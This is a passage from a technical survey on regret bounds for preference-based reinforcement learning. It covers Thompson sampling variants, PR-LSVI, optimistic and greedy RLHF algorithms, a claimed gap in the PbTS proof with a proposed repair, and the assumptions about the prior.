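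In the example with a million functions, the best option is worth 1 under the exception and 0.5 under the others. Each round therefore multiplies the exception's weight relative to the others by $e^{0.5\lambda}$, even if the learner only plays A. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exception weighs as much as all the others combined after about 280 rounds.

The bonus also has a drawback when B is worth 0. The exception's weight grows until the learner tries B and sees the low reward, and then it starts growing again. In the long run, the learner tries B in a fraction $\lambda/(2\eta)$ of the rounds. A larger $\lambda$ therefore speeds up the discovery of good options but wastes more rounds on bad ones. Over a million rounds with $\eta = 1$ and noiseless rewards, setting $\lambda \approx 0.007$ makes the regret about 1,900 whether B is good or bad. Ordinary posterior sampling has an expected regret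 of about 316,000 if B is good. The value of $\lambda$ that equalizes the regret in the two cases shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so in this example the regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

The reweighted distribution is no longer a posterior on the true reward, because part of each function's weight comes from the bonus rather than from evidence. It is also harder to sample from, and the paper notes that the learner has to use approximate Markov chain Monte Carlo methods.

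The same bonus would not work with preferences, because they do not reveal the level of the reward. A function under which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5 still ranks A first, but it gets the same bonus as the exception. If the class contains such shifted functions, the bonus stops favouring exploration. A bonus for preference feedback has to depend on differences in reward, such as the difference between the best option and the one the learner compared it with.

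Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted Feel-Good Thompson sampling to contextual dueling bandits with a reward that is linear in $d$ features. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, selects the two options independently, and its bonus uses this independence to remove a cross term from the analysis. Such terms arise, for example, when squaring the error in a reward difference, which gives a product of the two options' errors. If the options are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages.

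The regret of FGTS.CDB is of order $d\sqrt{T}$. Li and colleagues call this nearly minimax-optimal, meaning that no algorithm can have a much lower worst-case regret. Ignoring $\kappa$ and logarithms, it is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ smaller than the reward term in the bound for PbTS with linear rewards, although that bound also covers multi-step episodes. On synthetic data, FGTS.CDB outperformed earlier algorithms by a large margin.

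### Adding noise to the best fit

In posterior sampling, the randomness that drives exploration comes from the learner's uncertainty. A learner can also explore by adding random noise to its best estimate, as Wu and Sun do in Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), which needs no prior.

PR-LSVI assumes that each state and action has a known vector of $d$ features, and that both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. Any environment with a finite table of states and actions satisfies this with $d = SA$. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the sum of the features along a trajectory, so that the trajectory's reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta^*$ for an unknown vector $\theta^*$. In round $t$, the learner computes the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_t$ from past answers and draws

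$$\theta_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta_t,\ \sigma^2\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma_{t-1} = I + \sum_{i<t,\ \text{queried}} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad x_i = \phi(\tau^0_i)-\phi(\tau^1_i).$$

The noise is larger in directions where past comparisons give less information. The learner adds similar noise to its estimates of future value, which it computes backwards from the last step by least squares. Where it has too little data about a state and action, it replaces the estimate with the highest possible future reward, since noise would otherwise produce absurd values there. It then follows the policy that is best under the noisy estimates and compares it with the previous round's policy.

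In linear problems, the usual alternative to adding noise to the reward is a bonus proportional to the uncertainty about each option. With preferences, the uncertainty concerns whole trajectories and does not split into a sum over steps, so standard dynamic programming can't maximise the bonus. The noisy reward is still linear in the features, so it splits into steps and planning stays easy. With the logistic link, the likelihood is concave and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Wu and Sun describe it as the first algorithm for preference feedback, even in the tabular case, that is computationally efficient and has sublinear worst-case regret.

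### How wide the noise must be

The proof needs the learner to overestimate its possible gain over the comparator often enough. Let $z^*_t = V^* - V(\pi^1_t)$ be the largest true gain of any policy over the comparator, and let $z_t$ be the gain of the learner's plan under its noisy estimates. A round is optimistic if $z_t \geq z^*_t$. As in the analysis of PbTS, subtracting the comparator removes the unknown level of the reward.

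For a direction $x$ in feature space, write $\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{x^\top\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}x}$. With high probability, the estimate's error in the reward difference $x^\top\theta^*$ is at most $e\lVert x\rVert$ for some number $e$. The noise in that direction has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert x\rVert$. If $\sigma = e$, noise at least one standard deviation above its mean cancels even the largest plausible error, and noise this large occurs with probability 15.9%. The noise in the value estimates must do the same. It is independent of the reward noise, so the probability that both are large enough is at least $0.159^2$, or 2.5%.

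| Noise width relative to the largest plausible error | Guaranteed probability of an optimistic round | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0000001% | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.05% | 1,900 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 11 |

The last column is the inverse of the probability. It enters the proof as follows. Let $z^-_t$ be the smallest gain that noise of plausible size could produce. Then

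$$z^*_t - z^-_t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[z_t - z^-_t \mid \text{optimistic}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z_t - z^-_t\big]}{\Pr(\text{optimistic})}.$$

The left inequality holds because $z_t$ is at least $z^*_t$ in optimistic rounds. The right one holds because $z_t - z^-_t$ is almost never negative, so its average over optimistic outcomes cannot exceed its overall average divided by the probability of optimism. The proof accounts separately for the rare cases of implausibly large noise. The numerator measures the spread of the noisy estimates, which shrinks as data accumulate. A learner that is optimistic only once in forty rounds therefore has at most about forty times the regret that the spread alone would suggest. Wider noise makes optimism more frequent but also increases the spread.

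In posterior sampling, the optimal value under the sampled reward equals the true optimal value on average. PR-LSVI lacks this equality, so it requires $\sigma$ to be of order $\sqrt{d}$, with another factor for the link function. Its sampling distribution is therefore roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as wide as a normal approximation to the posterior, a factor that posterior sampling avoids.

### The regret of PR-LSVI

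Wu and Sun's Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \tilde O\Big(\epsilon T\sqrt{d} + \gamma\, d^3 H^{5/2}\sqrt{T} + \gamma^3 d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\Big), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$ and $\epsilon$ is again the threshold for a query. This is worst-case regret for the same pair of policies as in the Bayesian analysis. In $T$ alone, the trade-off between regret and queries is also the same.

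Most of the dependence on dimension comes from learning the transition rule. The reward part of the proof contributes only $\gamma d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$. One factor of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the estimate's error, one from the length of a random vector in $d$ dimensions, and one from the number of directions the learner has to explore. But the reward noise also inflates the value estimates, and the learner needs wider noise in those estimates to offset the resulting errors, which adds another $d^{3/2}$.

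The last term in the bound doesn't grow with $T$, but with six states, two actions, ten-step episodes and the logistic link, it exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first $10^{20}$ rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose. The query bound, $d^4\gamma^4/\epsilon^2$, also seems loose, because the algorithm queries only when $\lVert x\rVert$ exceeds a multiple of $\epsilon/\sigma$, and the argument that the proof uses for regret shows that this can happen at most on the order of $d^2\gamma^2/\epsilon^2$ times.

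The factor $\gamma$ contains $\sqrt{\kappa}$, rather than the $\kappa$ in the bound for PbTS, only because of a mistake in the proof. Converting a squared error in probability into a squared error in reward introduces a factor of $\kappa^2$, but the proof uses $\kappa$. For a general link function, $\gamma$ should be $\sqrt{\kappa^2+B^2}$.

For the logistic link, measuring errors in probability with the Hellinger distance recovers the smaller value. This distance gives more weight to errors at probabilities close to 0 or 1, which partly makes up for the logistic curve's small slope there. The same change should reduce $\kappa$ to $\sqrt{\kappa}$ in the bound for PbTS.

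### Choosing an optimistic reward function

A learner can also dispense with randomness in its estimate and pick the reward function that best combines fit to the data with a high attainable value. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study this approach for language models. There, the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before preference training. For a single prompt, the objective is

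$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r^*(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $a$ is a response. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $\pi$ differs from the reference policy and is zero if they are identical. The policy that maximises this objective for a reward function $r$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$.

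In each round, the optimistic learner solves

$$\max_r\ \Big\{\log\text{-likelihood}(r) + \alpha\Big(\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(a)]\Big)\Big\}$$

and then follows the optimal policy for the solution. A larger $\alpha$ makes it more optimistic. Subtracting the reward of the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ has the same purpose as subtracting the comparator in the regret analysis of PbTS, but here the learner actually computes it.

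Subtracting the reward of one policy, the calibration policy, makes the learner optimistic about responses whose advantage over that policy is uncertain. Li and Yan show that this optimism fails if the learner then collects comparisons that leave the advantage uncertain. An existing algorithm, VPO, keeps the calibration policy fixed and draws both responses of each pair from the current policy.

The example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy that mostly picks the good response. If the first comparison doesn't include the good response, the data contain no information about its reward. The learner can then increase its objective by assigning the lowest possible reward to the good response and the highest to the two bad ones, because this maximises the apparent gain over the calibration policy. The next policy almost never produces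 the good response, so the new comparisons are almost always between bad responses and the error persists.

Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward, with $r_{\max}/\beta \ge 3$. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least $4/(9e)$, about 16%, the learner loses at least 0.5 in every round from the second until round $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$. The factor of 4/9 is the probability that both initial responses are bad. If they are, each later response in that period is the good one with probability at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, so the learner misses the good response throughout the period with probability about $1/e$. If $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the period lasts about 11,000 rounds. The result holds for every positive $\alpha$, so tuning the degree of optimism cannot prevent this failure.

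One possible fix is to draw one response of each pair from the calibration policy. Li and Yan interpret two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, as drawing that response from the reference policy. Their second lower bound covers a case in which the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Comparisons with the common response barely distinguish the two rare ones. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by improving the comparator in stages.

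This second lower bound is much weaker, guaranteeing a loss of only 0.01 per round with probability 1/64. If $r_{\max} = 10$ and the reference policy produces each good response once in 10,000 attempts, the bound applies for 10,000 rounds but implies an average regret of only about 1.6. It shows that a fixed comparator can waste comparisons, but not that the waste is large in practice.

Li and Yan's own algorithm uses the current policy for calibration and, like PbTS and PR-LSVI, compares each new policy with the previous one. Each new policy favours responses whose advantage over the previous policy is uncertain, and the next comparison, between these two policies, tests that advantage. In the first example, if the current policy gives only the two bad responses, the optimistic reward function now gives the untried good response a high reward and the bad ones low rewards, so the next policy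 tries the good response.

Their theorem covers a single prompt with $A$ possible responses and holds with high probability for any fixed reward function. Without the penalty, the regret is of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}r_{\max}^{3/2} + A^2 r_{\max}\big)\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms. The reward range enters only as a power, although the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. With ten responses and rewards between 0 and 10, the bound becomes informative after about 40,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. The reward term for PbTS takes nearly a billion rounds on the same problem.

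With the penalty, Li and Yan state a rate of $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where the exponent is about 0.505 for $\beta = 0.02$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 1$. For each pair of responses, their bound takes the smaller of two terms. The first grows exponentially with the difference in reward, while the second does not but grows faster with $T$. They choose $\alpha$ to balance the second term against the rest of the bound, which gives the stated rate.

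The theorem treats every response as a separate unknown, so it has little relevance to a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens. A version for large models would need to share information between responses, as Chen and colleagues' bound does through known features.

### When greedy estimates are enough

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and follows its optimal policy under the penalised objective, without adding noise or a bonus. In each round, the learner draws one response from this greedy policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference between them and refits the reward function. Rewards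 lie between 0 and 1.

This works because every policy that could be optimal has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1. Such a policy gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. The policy is random because the objective has no deterministic optimum. Without the penalty, a greedy learner may never try an option that its first estimate rates too low, as in the earlier example where it compared A with A forever. With the penalty, a uniform reference policy over A and B, and $\beta = 1$, the greedy policy picks B at least 18% of the time whatever its estimate.

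The penalty also makes errors cheaper. For an estimate $\hat r$, Wu and colleagues bound the loss of its optimal policy $\hat\pi$ by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(a) - r^*(a))^2\big],$$

where the average runs over responses from a policy between $\hat\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The loss is quadratic in the error because the penalised objective is smooth and flat at its maximum, so a small step away from the optimum costs almost nothing. Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner switch entirely to a slightly worse response, and the loss can be as large as the error. The bound may also subtract any constant from $\hat r$, because this does not change $\hat\pi$. The proof uses this freedom to turn the error into one about reward differences, which preferences can correct.

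If the error after $t$ rounds is about $1/\sqrt{t}$, the losses without the penalty add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$, or 2,000 after a million rounds. With the penalty, the losses are quadratic in the error, so they are about $1/t$ and add up to about $\ln T$, or 14. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is of order $e^{1/\beta}\,d\log(NT/\delta)$ for $N$ candidate reward functions with eluder dimension $d$ (defined here as a sum of squared uncertainties). Optimistic algorithms had already reached logarithmic regret with this penalty, so the rate is due to the penalized objective, not the greedy estimate.

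The exponential factor is the price of leaving exploration to the penalty. The proof in the appendix gives a larger one than the theorem states, with a bound of

$$\frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The exponent contains $2/\beta$ because the proof has to convert errors under one policy into errors under another, and their probabilities for the same response can differ by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. (It also makes the same slip with squares as the proof for PR-LSVI, but rewards between 0 and 1 limit the damage to a constant.)

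| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Guaranteed probability of B, uniform reference | Factor in front of $d\log(NT/\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 1.2 million |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 53 billion |

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations used six actions, contexts with five features and $\beta = 1$, and repeated each run five times. Greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative regret than the optimistic methods but otherwise behaved much like them. It also converged with $\beta = 1/2$ and $1/3$. All these penalties are strong enough to force substantial exploration, so the simulations did not test a weak penalty.

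The learner also explores by always drawing its second response from the reference policy, but the theorem's regret does not count that response. With a uniform reference policy, two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, the reference policy has a regret of 0.12 per round under the penalised objective. If the regret counted both policies, as it does for PbTS and PR-LSVI, it would grow linearly with $T$. Drawing both responses from the greedy policy would seem to restore logarithmic regret, but would add another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ to the bound.

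The theorem also does not imply low regret in the reward itself. The policy that maximises the penalised objective can earn up to $\beta\ln(1/p)$ less reward than the best response, where $p$ is the reference policy's probability of giving that response. For $p = 1/1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.014, which makes the factor in the regret bound exceed $10^{62}$.

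Greedy sampling has a guarantee even when no reward function explains the preferences, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A posterior over reward functions cannot represent such preferences. Wu and colleagues measure regret in this case by how well the learner's policy does against its strongest opponent, again with the penalty. The regret is still logarithmic in $T$, although the constant in the appendix grows like $e^{9/\beta}$.

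### Which regret and which objective

The four guarantees for preference feedback all concern worst-case regret, but for different problems and objectives. Unlike the Bayesian bound for PbTS, none of them covers both a general class of reward functions and an unknown transition rule.

| Algorithm | Problem | What the regret measures | Growth with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun | Many steps, linear rewards and transitions | Reward of both policies | $\sqrt{T}$ |
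| FGTS.CDB, Li and colleagues | One step, linear rewards | Reward in a contextual duel | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Optimism with a moving comparator, Li and Yan | One prompt, a finite list of responses | Reward of the current policy, minus the penalty if $\beta > 0$ | $\sqrt{T}$ without the penalty, $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ with it |
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | One step, general reward functions or preferences | Penalised objective of the greedy policy only | $\log T$ |

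## Which draws must be independent of which

Worst-case proofs treat the true reward as fixed, so the question of whether it is independent of the learner's draws does not arise. In the proof for PbTS, the true reward, the posterior draw, the comparator and the trajectories are all random, and each step relies on a different relationship between them. The first step, which replaces the optimal value with the optimal value under the posterior draw, only requires the draw and the true reward to have the same distribution given the history. It would hold even if the two were always equal. Some later steps also require independence, and the one that covers rounds without a query assumes an independence that PbTS does not provide.

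### Two draws in the version space

The lemma that bounds the total disagreement between two posterior draws does not require them to be independent. The probability that at least one of them lies outside the version space is at most $2\delta$, even if the draws are dependent. Independence would reduce this bound to $2\delta - \delta^2$, which for $\delta = 1/10{,}000$ is 0.00019999 instead of 0.0002.

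If both draws lie in the version space, their disagreement is again at most the largest disagreement between any two of its members, however the draws depend on each other. In the earlier normal example, two independent draws disagree by $1.13\sigma$ on average. Two draws that always fall equally far from the mean on opposite sides disagree by $1.60\sigma$ on average, the most that any dependence can produce. The proof allows for about $7.8\sigma$, well above both averages.

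The largest disagreement covers the drawn transition rule, just as it covers a reward draw that selects its own trajectories. The drawn rule influences which states the learner visits and therefore where the proof measures its error.

### What the comparator may depend on

The decomposition of regret replaces the comparator's true value with its value under the draw, and this is where independence first matters. For any comparator $\pi^1_t$, the dynamics error and the reward error add up on average to

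$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^1_t)\big].$$

The first term is the regret of the current policy, so the decomposition is exact if the other two terms cancel. They cancel if the sampled reward model and the true one are each independent of the comparator given the history, because both terms are then the comparator's average value under the posterior.

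The previous round's policy meets this condition because the learner chose it before making the current draw. Wu and Sun give the same reason for using it in PR-LSVI, where it makes the comparator independent of the current round's noise.

Wu and Sun include the learner's past draws in the history for the lemma on disagreement but, as mentioned earlier, omit them from the regret proof. The omission is harmless because the previous policy is still independent of the true reward given the recorded trajectories and answers, even though the history no longer determines that policy. The learner produced it from those records and fresh random numbers that are independent of the true reward.

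A learner might make a new draw only every hundred rounds, perhaps because planning takes a lot of computation. If it compares each round's policy with the previous round's, then from the second round of each hundred-round block onwards, both policies come from the same draw and the learner compares a policy with itself. It should use the policy from the previous block for the comparison instead.

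### A second draw as the comparator

The comparator can also come from the current round if the learner makes a second, separate draw for it. Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) does this. Suppose that an episode is a single choice of action. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two independent posterior draws, and let $a$, $a'$ and $a^*$ be the best actions under $r$, $r'$ and $r^*$. Since $r$ and $r^*$ have the same distribution given the history, so do their highest rewards, and

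$$\mathbb{E}[r^*(a^*) - r^*(a)] = \mathbb{E}[r(a) - r^*(a)].$$

The action $a'$ depends only on $r'$, which is independent of both $r$ and $r^*$ given the history. Its average reward is therefore the same under both, so $\mathbb{E}[r(a')] = \mathbb{E}[r^*(a')]$. Subtracting this equality from the right-hand side gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*(a^*) - r^*(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(a)-r(a')) - (r^*(a)-r^*(a'))\big].$$

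If one draw supplies both actions, then $a' = a$ whenever the best action is unique. The right-hand side is then zero, while the regret on the left may be large. The step $\mathbb{E}[r(a')] = \mathbb{E}[r^*(a')]$ fails because $a'$ is now chosen using $r$ itself.

The earlier example shows the size of the effect. With probability 0.7, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0; otherwise the values are reversed. The current policy's expected regret is 0.42.

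| Comparator | Its average reward under the draw | Its average true reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy, which plays A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Best option under a second draw | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Best option under the same draw | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Truly best option, chosen by an expert | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The last row covers a comparator that depends on the truth, such as an answer written by an expert who already knows what is wanted. The reward error then overstates the regret, so an upper bound on the error also bounds the regret, though more loosely. The learner could do better by updating its posterior on the expert's choice before making its own draw. A comparator that depends on the learner's draw is more dangerous, because the reward error can then show none of the regret.

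The rest of Wu and Sun's proof doesn't depend on which of the two valid comparators the learner uses. It should therefore also apply to a learner that draws two complete models per round and queries every time, as DPS does. For exact posterior draws, this would give DPS a regret bound that holds after any number of rounds and for general classes of reward functions, whereas Novoseller and colleagues prove an asymptotic rate for linear rewards. The learner's two policies also have the same expected regret in every round, so the proof no longer needs to shift the comparator's regret by one round. However, the learner must solve a second planning problem each round.

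*A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses two draws per round. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the performance of a catalyst. In this paper, the learner sees only which of two inputs is better. The algorithm draws two functions from an approximate posterior and compares the best input under each.

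This works partly because of a property that Lazzaro and colleagues call anchor independence. For a given draw $r$, the input $x$ that maximises $r(x) - r(x')$ is the same for every $x'$, because $r(x')$ does not depend on $x$. The learner can therefore choose each input without considering the other. An optimistic learner would add a bonus for uncertainty about the difference, and that bonus depends on both inputs. Anchor independence is a property of the maximisation and holds even if both inputs come from the same draw, so the statistical independence comes from making two separate draws.

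With high probability, the regret is of order $\Gamma(T)\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma(T)$ is the most information that $T$ comparisons could provide about the function. This matches the known rate for Thompson sampling with numerical observations. The bound holds for any fixed function of limited complexity and relies on widening the approximate posterior, so it doesn't assume that the sampled and true functions have the same distribution given the data.

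Lazzaro and colleagues prefer two draws partly because this treats both inputs alike, which they consider useful when people or language models judge. They contrast their approach with an earlier optimistic method that reuses an input from the previous round and has a weaker bound, of order $(T\,\Gamma(T))^{3/4}$. Reuse probably doesn't fully explain the weaker bound, since PbTS also reuses an earlier choice and its regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ when it always queries.

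### Separate draws for rewards and transitions

PbTS has one posterior for the reward function and another for the transition rule, and draws from them separately. This is equivalent to drawing from the joint posterior only if the two are independent given the history. Independent priors guarantee this, because each piece of evidence then bears on only one of the two unknowns:

$$\Pr(r,P \mid \mathcal{H}_t) \;\propto\; \Big[\rho(r)\prod_{\text{answers}}\Phi\big(r(\tau^+)-r(\tau^-)\big)\Big]\times\Big[\rho_P(P)\prod_{\text{steps}}P(s' \mid s,a)\Big].$$

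Here $\rho_P$ is the prior on transition rules. Given the trajectories, the person's answers depend only on the reward, and given the actions, the state changes depend only on the transition rule. If the prior correlated the reward with the transition rule, it would not split into two factors, and updating each separately would leave out the correlation.

Separate draws also break the first step of the proof in the earlier door example, where the reward of 1 is always in the room the door leads to. If opening the door is the only possible action, the learner always earns 1 and has no regret. But a separately drawn reward function and transition rule agree on the room only half the time, so the optimal value under the draws averages 0.5. Substituting this average for the true optimal value would give a regret of −0.5, which is impossible.

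### Rounds without a query

PbTS skips the query if two fresh posterior draws disagree by at most $\epsilon$ on average about the reward difference between the round's trajectories. To bound the cost of skipping, Wu and Sun need to show that, in each round,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{no query}\}\Big(\big(r_t(\tau^0_t)-r_t(\tau^1_t)\big)-\big(r^*(\tau^0_t)-r^*(\tau^1_t)\big)\Big)\Big] \le \epsilon,$$

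where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\text{no query}\}$ is 1 in rounds without a query and 0 otherwise. Summing over the rounds gives the term $T\epsilon$ in the regret bound.

Their argument in Appendix C.2 first conditions on the history and both trajectories, which fixes whether the learner makes a query. It then uses the fact that $r_t$ and $r^*$ have the same posterior distribution given the history. But the expectation now also conditions on $\tau^0_t$, which the learner generated by following the optimal policy for $r_t$. This trajectory indicates that $r_t$ probably assigns it a high reward but gives no information about $r^*$, so the two distributions no longer match.

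If $r_t$ and $r^*$ still had the same distribution after conditioning on the trajectories, the average difference in the inequality would be zero for any threshold. A learner could then skip every query without doing any worse, which suggests that the assumption is wrong.

The conference paper and the March 2024 revision of the preprint both contain this step uncorrected, and Wu and Sun use it again for the version of their theorem with the sequential extrapolation coefficient. The objection does not affect a learner that queries in every round, because there is then no term for skipped rounds. It also does not affect the bound for queried rounds, because that part of the proof uses the largest disagreement in the version space.

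### A test with 100 options

The following test and the repair after it are new calculations, not published results. Suppose an episode is a choice among 100 options. Under the prior, each option is independently worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The threshold for a query is 0.04.

Two independent draws disagree about the value of a single option with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. Their average disagreement about the difference between two options is at most twice this, 0.0396, which is below the threshold, so the learner makes no query in the first round. The posterior therefore stays equal to the prior, and the learner makes no query in any later round.

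In each round, the draw contains at least one option worth 1 with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.634, and the learner then chooses such an option. The averages needed for the reward error are:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Current option's reward under the draw | 0.634 |
| Comparator's reward under the draw | 0.010 |
| Current option's true reward | 0.010 |
| Comparator's true reward | 0.010 |

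The average reward error is (0.634 − 0.010) − (0.010 − 0.010) = 0.624, whereas the published argument bounds it by 0.04. Each policy's average regret per round is also 0.624, because the best option is worth 0.634 on average and the learner's choice is worth 0.010. Over 10,000 rounds, the two policies' total regret is about 12,500, whereas the argument would limit it to 800. The learner does no better than picking options at random, and it never improves.

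The query rule fails here because it averages over draws the learner did not use to choose the options. Both options are usually worthless under two fresh draws, but the learner chose the current option because it is worth 1 under the draw in use.

Constant factors hidden in the theorem cannot explain the discrepancy. With $N$ options, each worth 1 with probability $1/N$, and a threshold of $4/N$, the learner still makes no queries. As $N$ grows, the loss per round stays near 0.63 while the threshold shrinks towards zero. With 10,000 options, the loss is about 1,600 times the threshold. The other terms in the regret bound grow only like $\sqrt{T}$, so for any fixed $N$ they cannot make up the difference once $T$ is large enough.

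The original rule still has a weaker guarantee. For any fixed pair of trajectories on which the learner would skip the query, the draw and the truth differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average. If the current policy could produce any of $K$ trajectories, summing these averages bounds the regret from a skipped round by $K\epsilon$. For a fixed problem with few trajectories, regret therefore still grows with $T$ at the rate in the theorem. In the test, however, $K\epsilon$ is 4, which is more than the learner can lose, and for a language model $K$ is enormous.

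The example is extreme because large disagreements are possible but rare, so the average disagreement is small. The damage is much smaller with normal distributions. If the 100 options had independent normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, two fresh draws would disagree about a pair by about $1.60\sigma$ on average. The best option under a draw would exceed the mean by about $2.51\sigma$, so the error in a skipped round could be about 1.6 times the threshold.

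PR-LSVI also draws its rewards from a normal distribution, and its proof accounts for this selection effect. The average disagreement equals $2\sigma\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{\pi}$, so a skipped query implies a bound on $\lVert x\rVert$, the uncertainty about the pair. This bounds the error of every plausible draw, including the one used to choose the trajectory. This step introduces a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which appears in the term $\epsilon T\sqrt{d}$ of PR-LSVI's bound.

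### A possible repair

The learner can fix the rule by testing the draw that it actually used. After running both policies, it keeps $r_t$ fixed, compares it with fresh posterior draws $r'$, and makes a query if

$$\mathbb{E}_{r'}\Big[\big|\big(r_t(\tau^0_t)-r_t(\tau^1_t)\big)-\big(r'(\tau^0_t)-r'(\tau^1_t)\big)\big|\Big] > \epsilon.$$

The true reward $r^*$ still follows the posterior after we condition on the history, both trajectories and $r_t$. This holds because the learner generates $r_t$ using only the history and fresh random numbers, and the new trajectories give information only about the transition rule. So $r^*$ has the same distribution as a fresh draw $r'$. If the learner skips the query, $r_t$ and $r^*$ therefore disagree by at most $\epsilon$ on average, which is the inequality needed for the proof.

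This argument uses the independence of the draw and the truth, which the disagreement lemma did not need. It also uses the independent priors again. In the door example, just seeing which room the door leads to would reveal where the reward is, so the true reward would no longer follow the posterior the learner used for its fresh draws.

Wu and Sun's bound on the number of queries still holds, because $r_t$ and $r'$ each follow the posterior given the history, so the probability that either lies outside the version space is as small as before. The posterior formula also stays the same, because the decision to query depends only on the learner's own draws and the observed trajectories. With the new rule, both parts of Theorem 5.4 hold as published, including the trade-off between regret and queries.

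In the test with 100 options, the learner using the new rule makes a query whenever the draw gives the current option a value of 1 and the comparator a value of 0. The average disagreement with fresh draws is then 1, far above the threshold. At the start, this happens in about 62% of rounds. In the other rounds, the draw gives both options the same value, the average disagreement is at most 0.02, and the learner skips the query.

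Each answer still gives the learner little information. With the logistic link, the first answer raises the probability that the current option is worth 1 from 1% to about 1.5%, or lowers it to about 0.5%. But the learner now collects such answers from the first round, whereas under the original rule it never collects any.

The new rule needs no more computation than the old one, since the learner already has $r_t$ and only has to sample $r'$. The fresh draws must be separate from $r_t$, because a learner that reused $r_t$ in place of $r'$ would always find zero disagreement and never ask the person anything.

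## Whether the prior must be right and the posterior exact

The proof for PbTS needs the posterior draw and the true reward to have the same distribution given the history. Wu and Sun make four assumptions that guarantee this, and Feng and Fu make the same four in their version for action-value functions.

| Assumption | Steps that use it |
|---|---|
| The true reward is a draw from a prior that the learner knows | Replacing true values with values under the draw, and showing that the draw usually falls in the version space |
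| The class of reward functions contains the true reward | Showing that the true reward usually lies in the version space |
| The person's answers follow the assumed link function | Computing the posterior, and converting probabilities into reward differences |
| The learner samples from the exact posterior | Every step that relies on the draw and the truth having the same distribution |

### A wrong prior in a single round

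The two-hypothesis example shows what happens when the prior is wrong. Under hypothesis 1, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. Under hypothesis 2, these values are swapped. The comparator plays A. The learner believes that hypothesis 1 has probability 0.7 and samples it with that probability, but hypothesis 1 is actually true with some other probability.

| Actual probability of hypothesis 1 | Expected regret of the current policy | Expected reward error |
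|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
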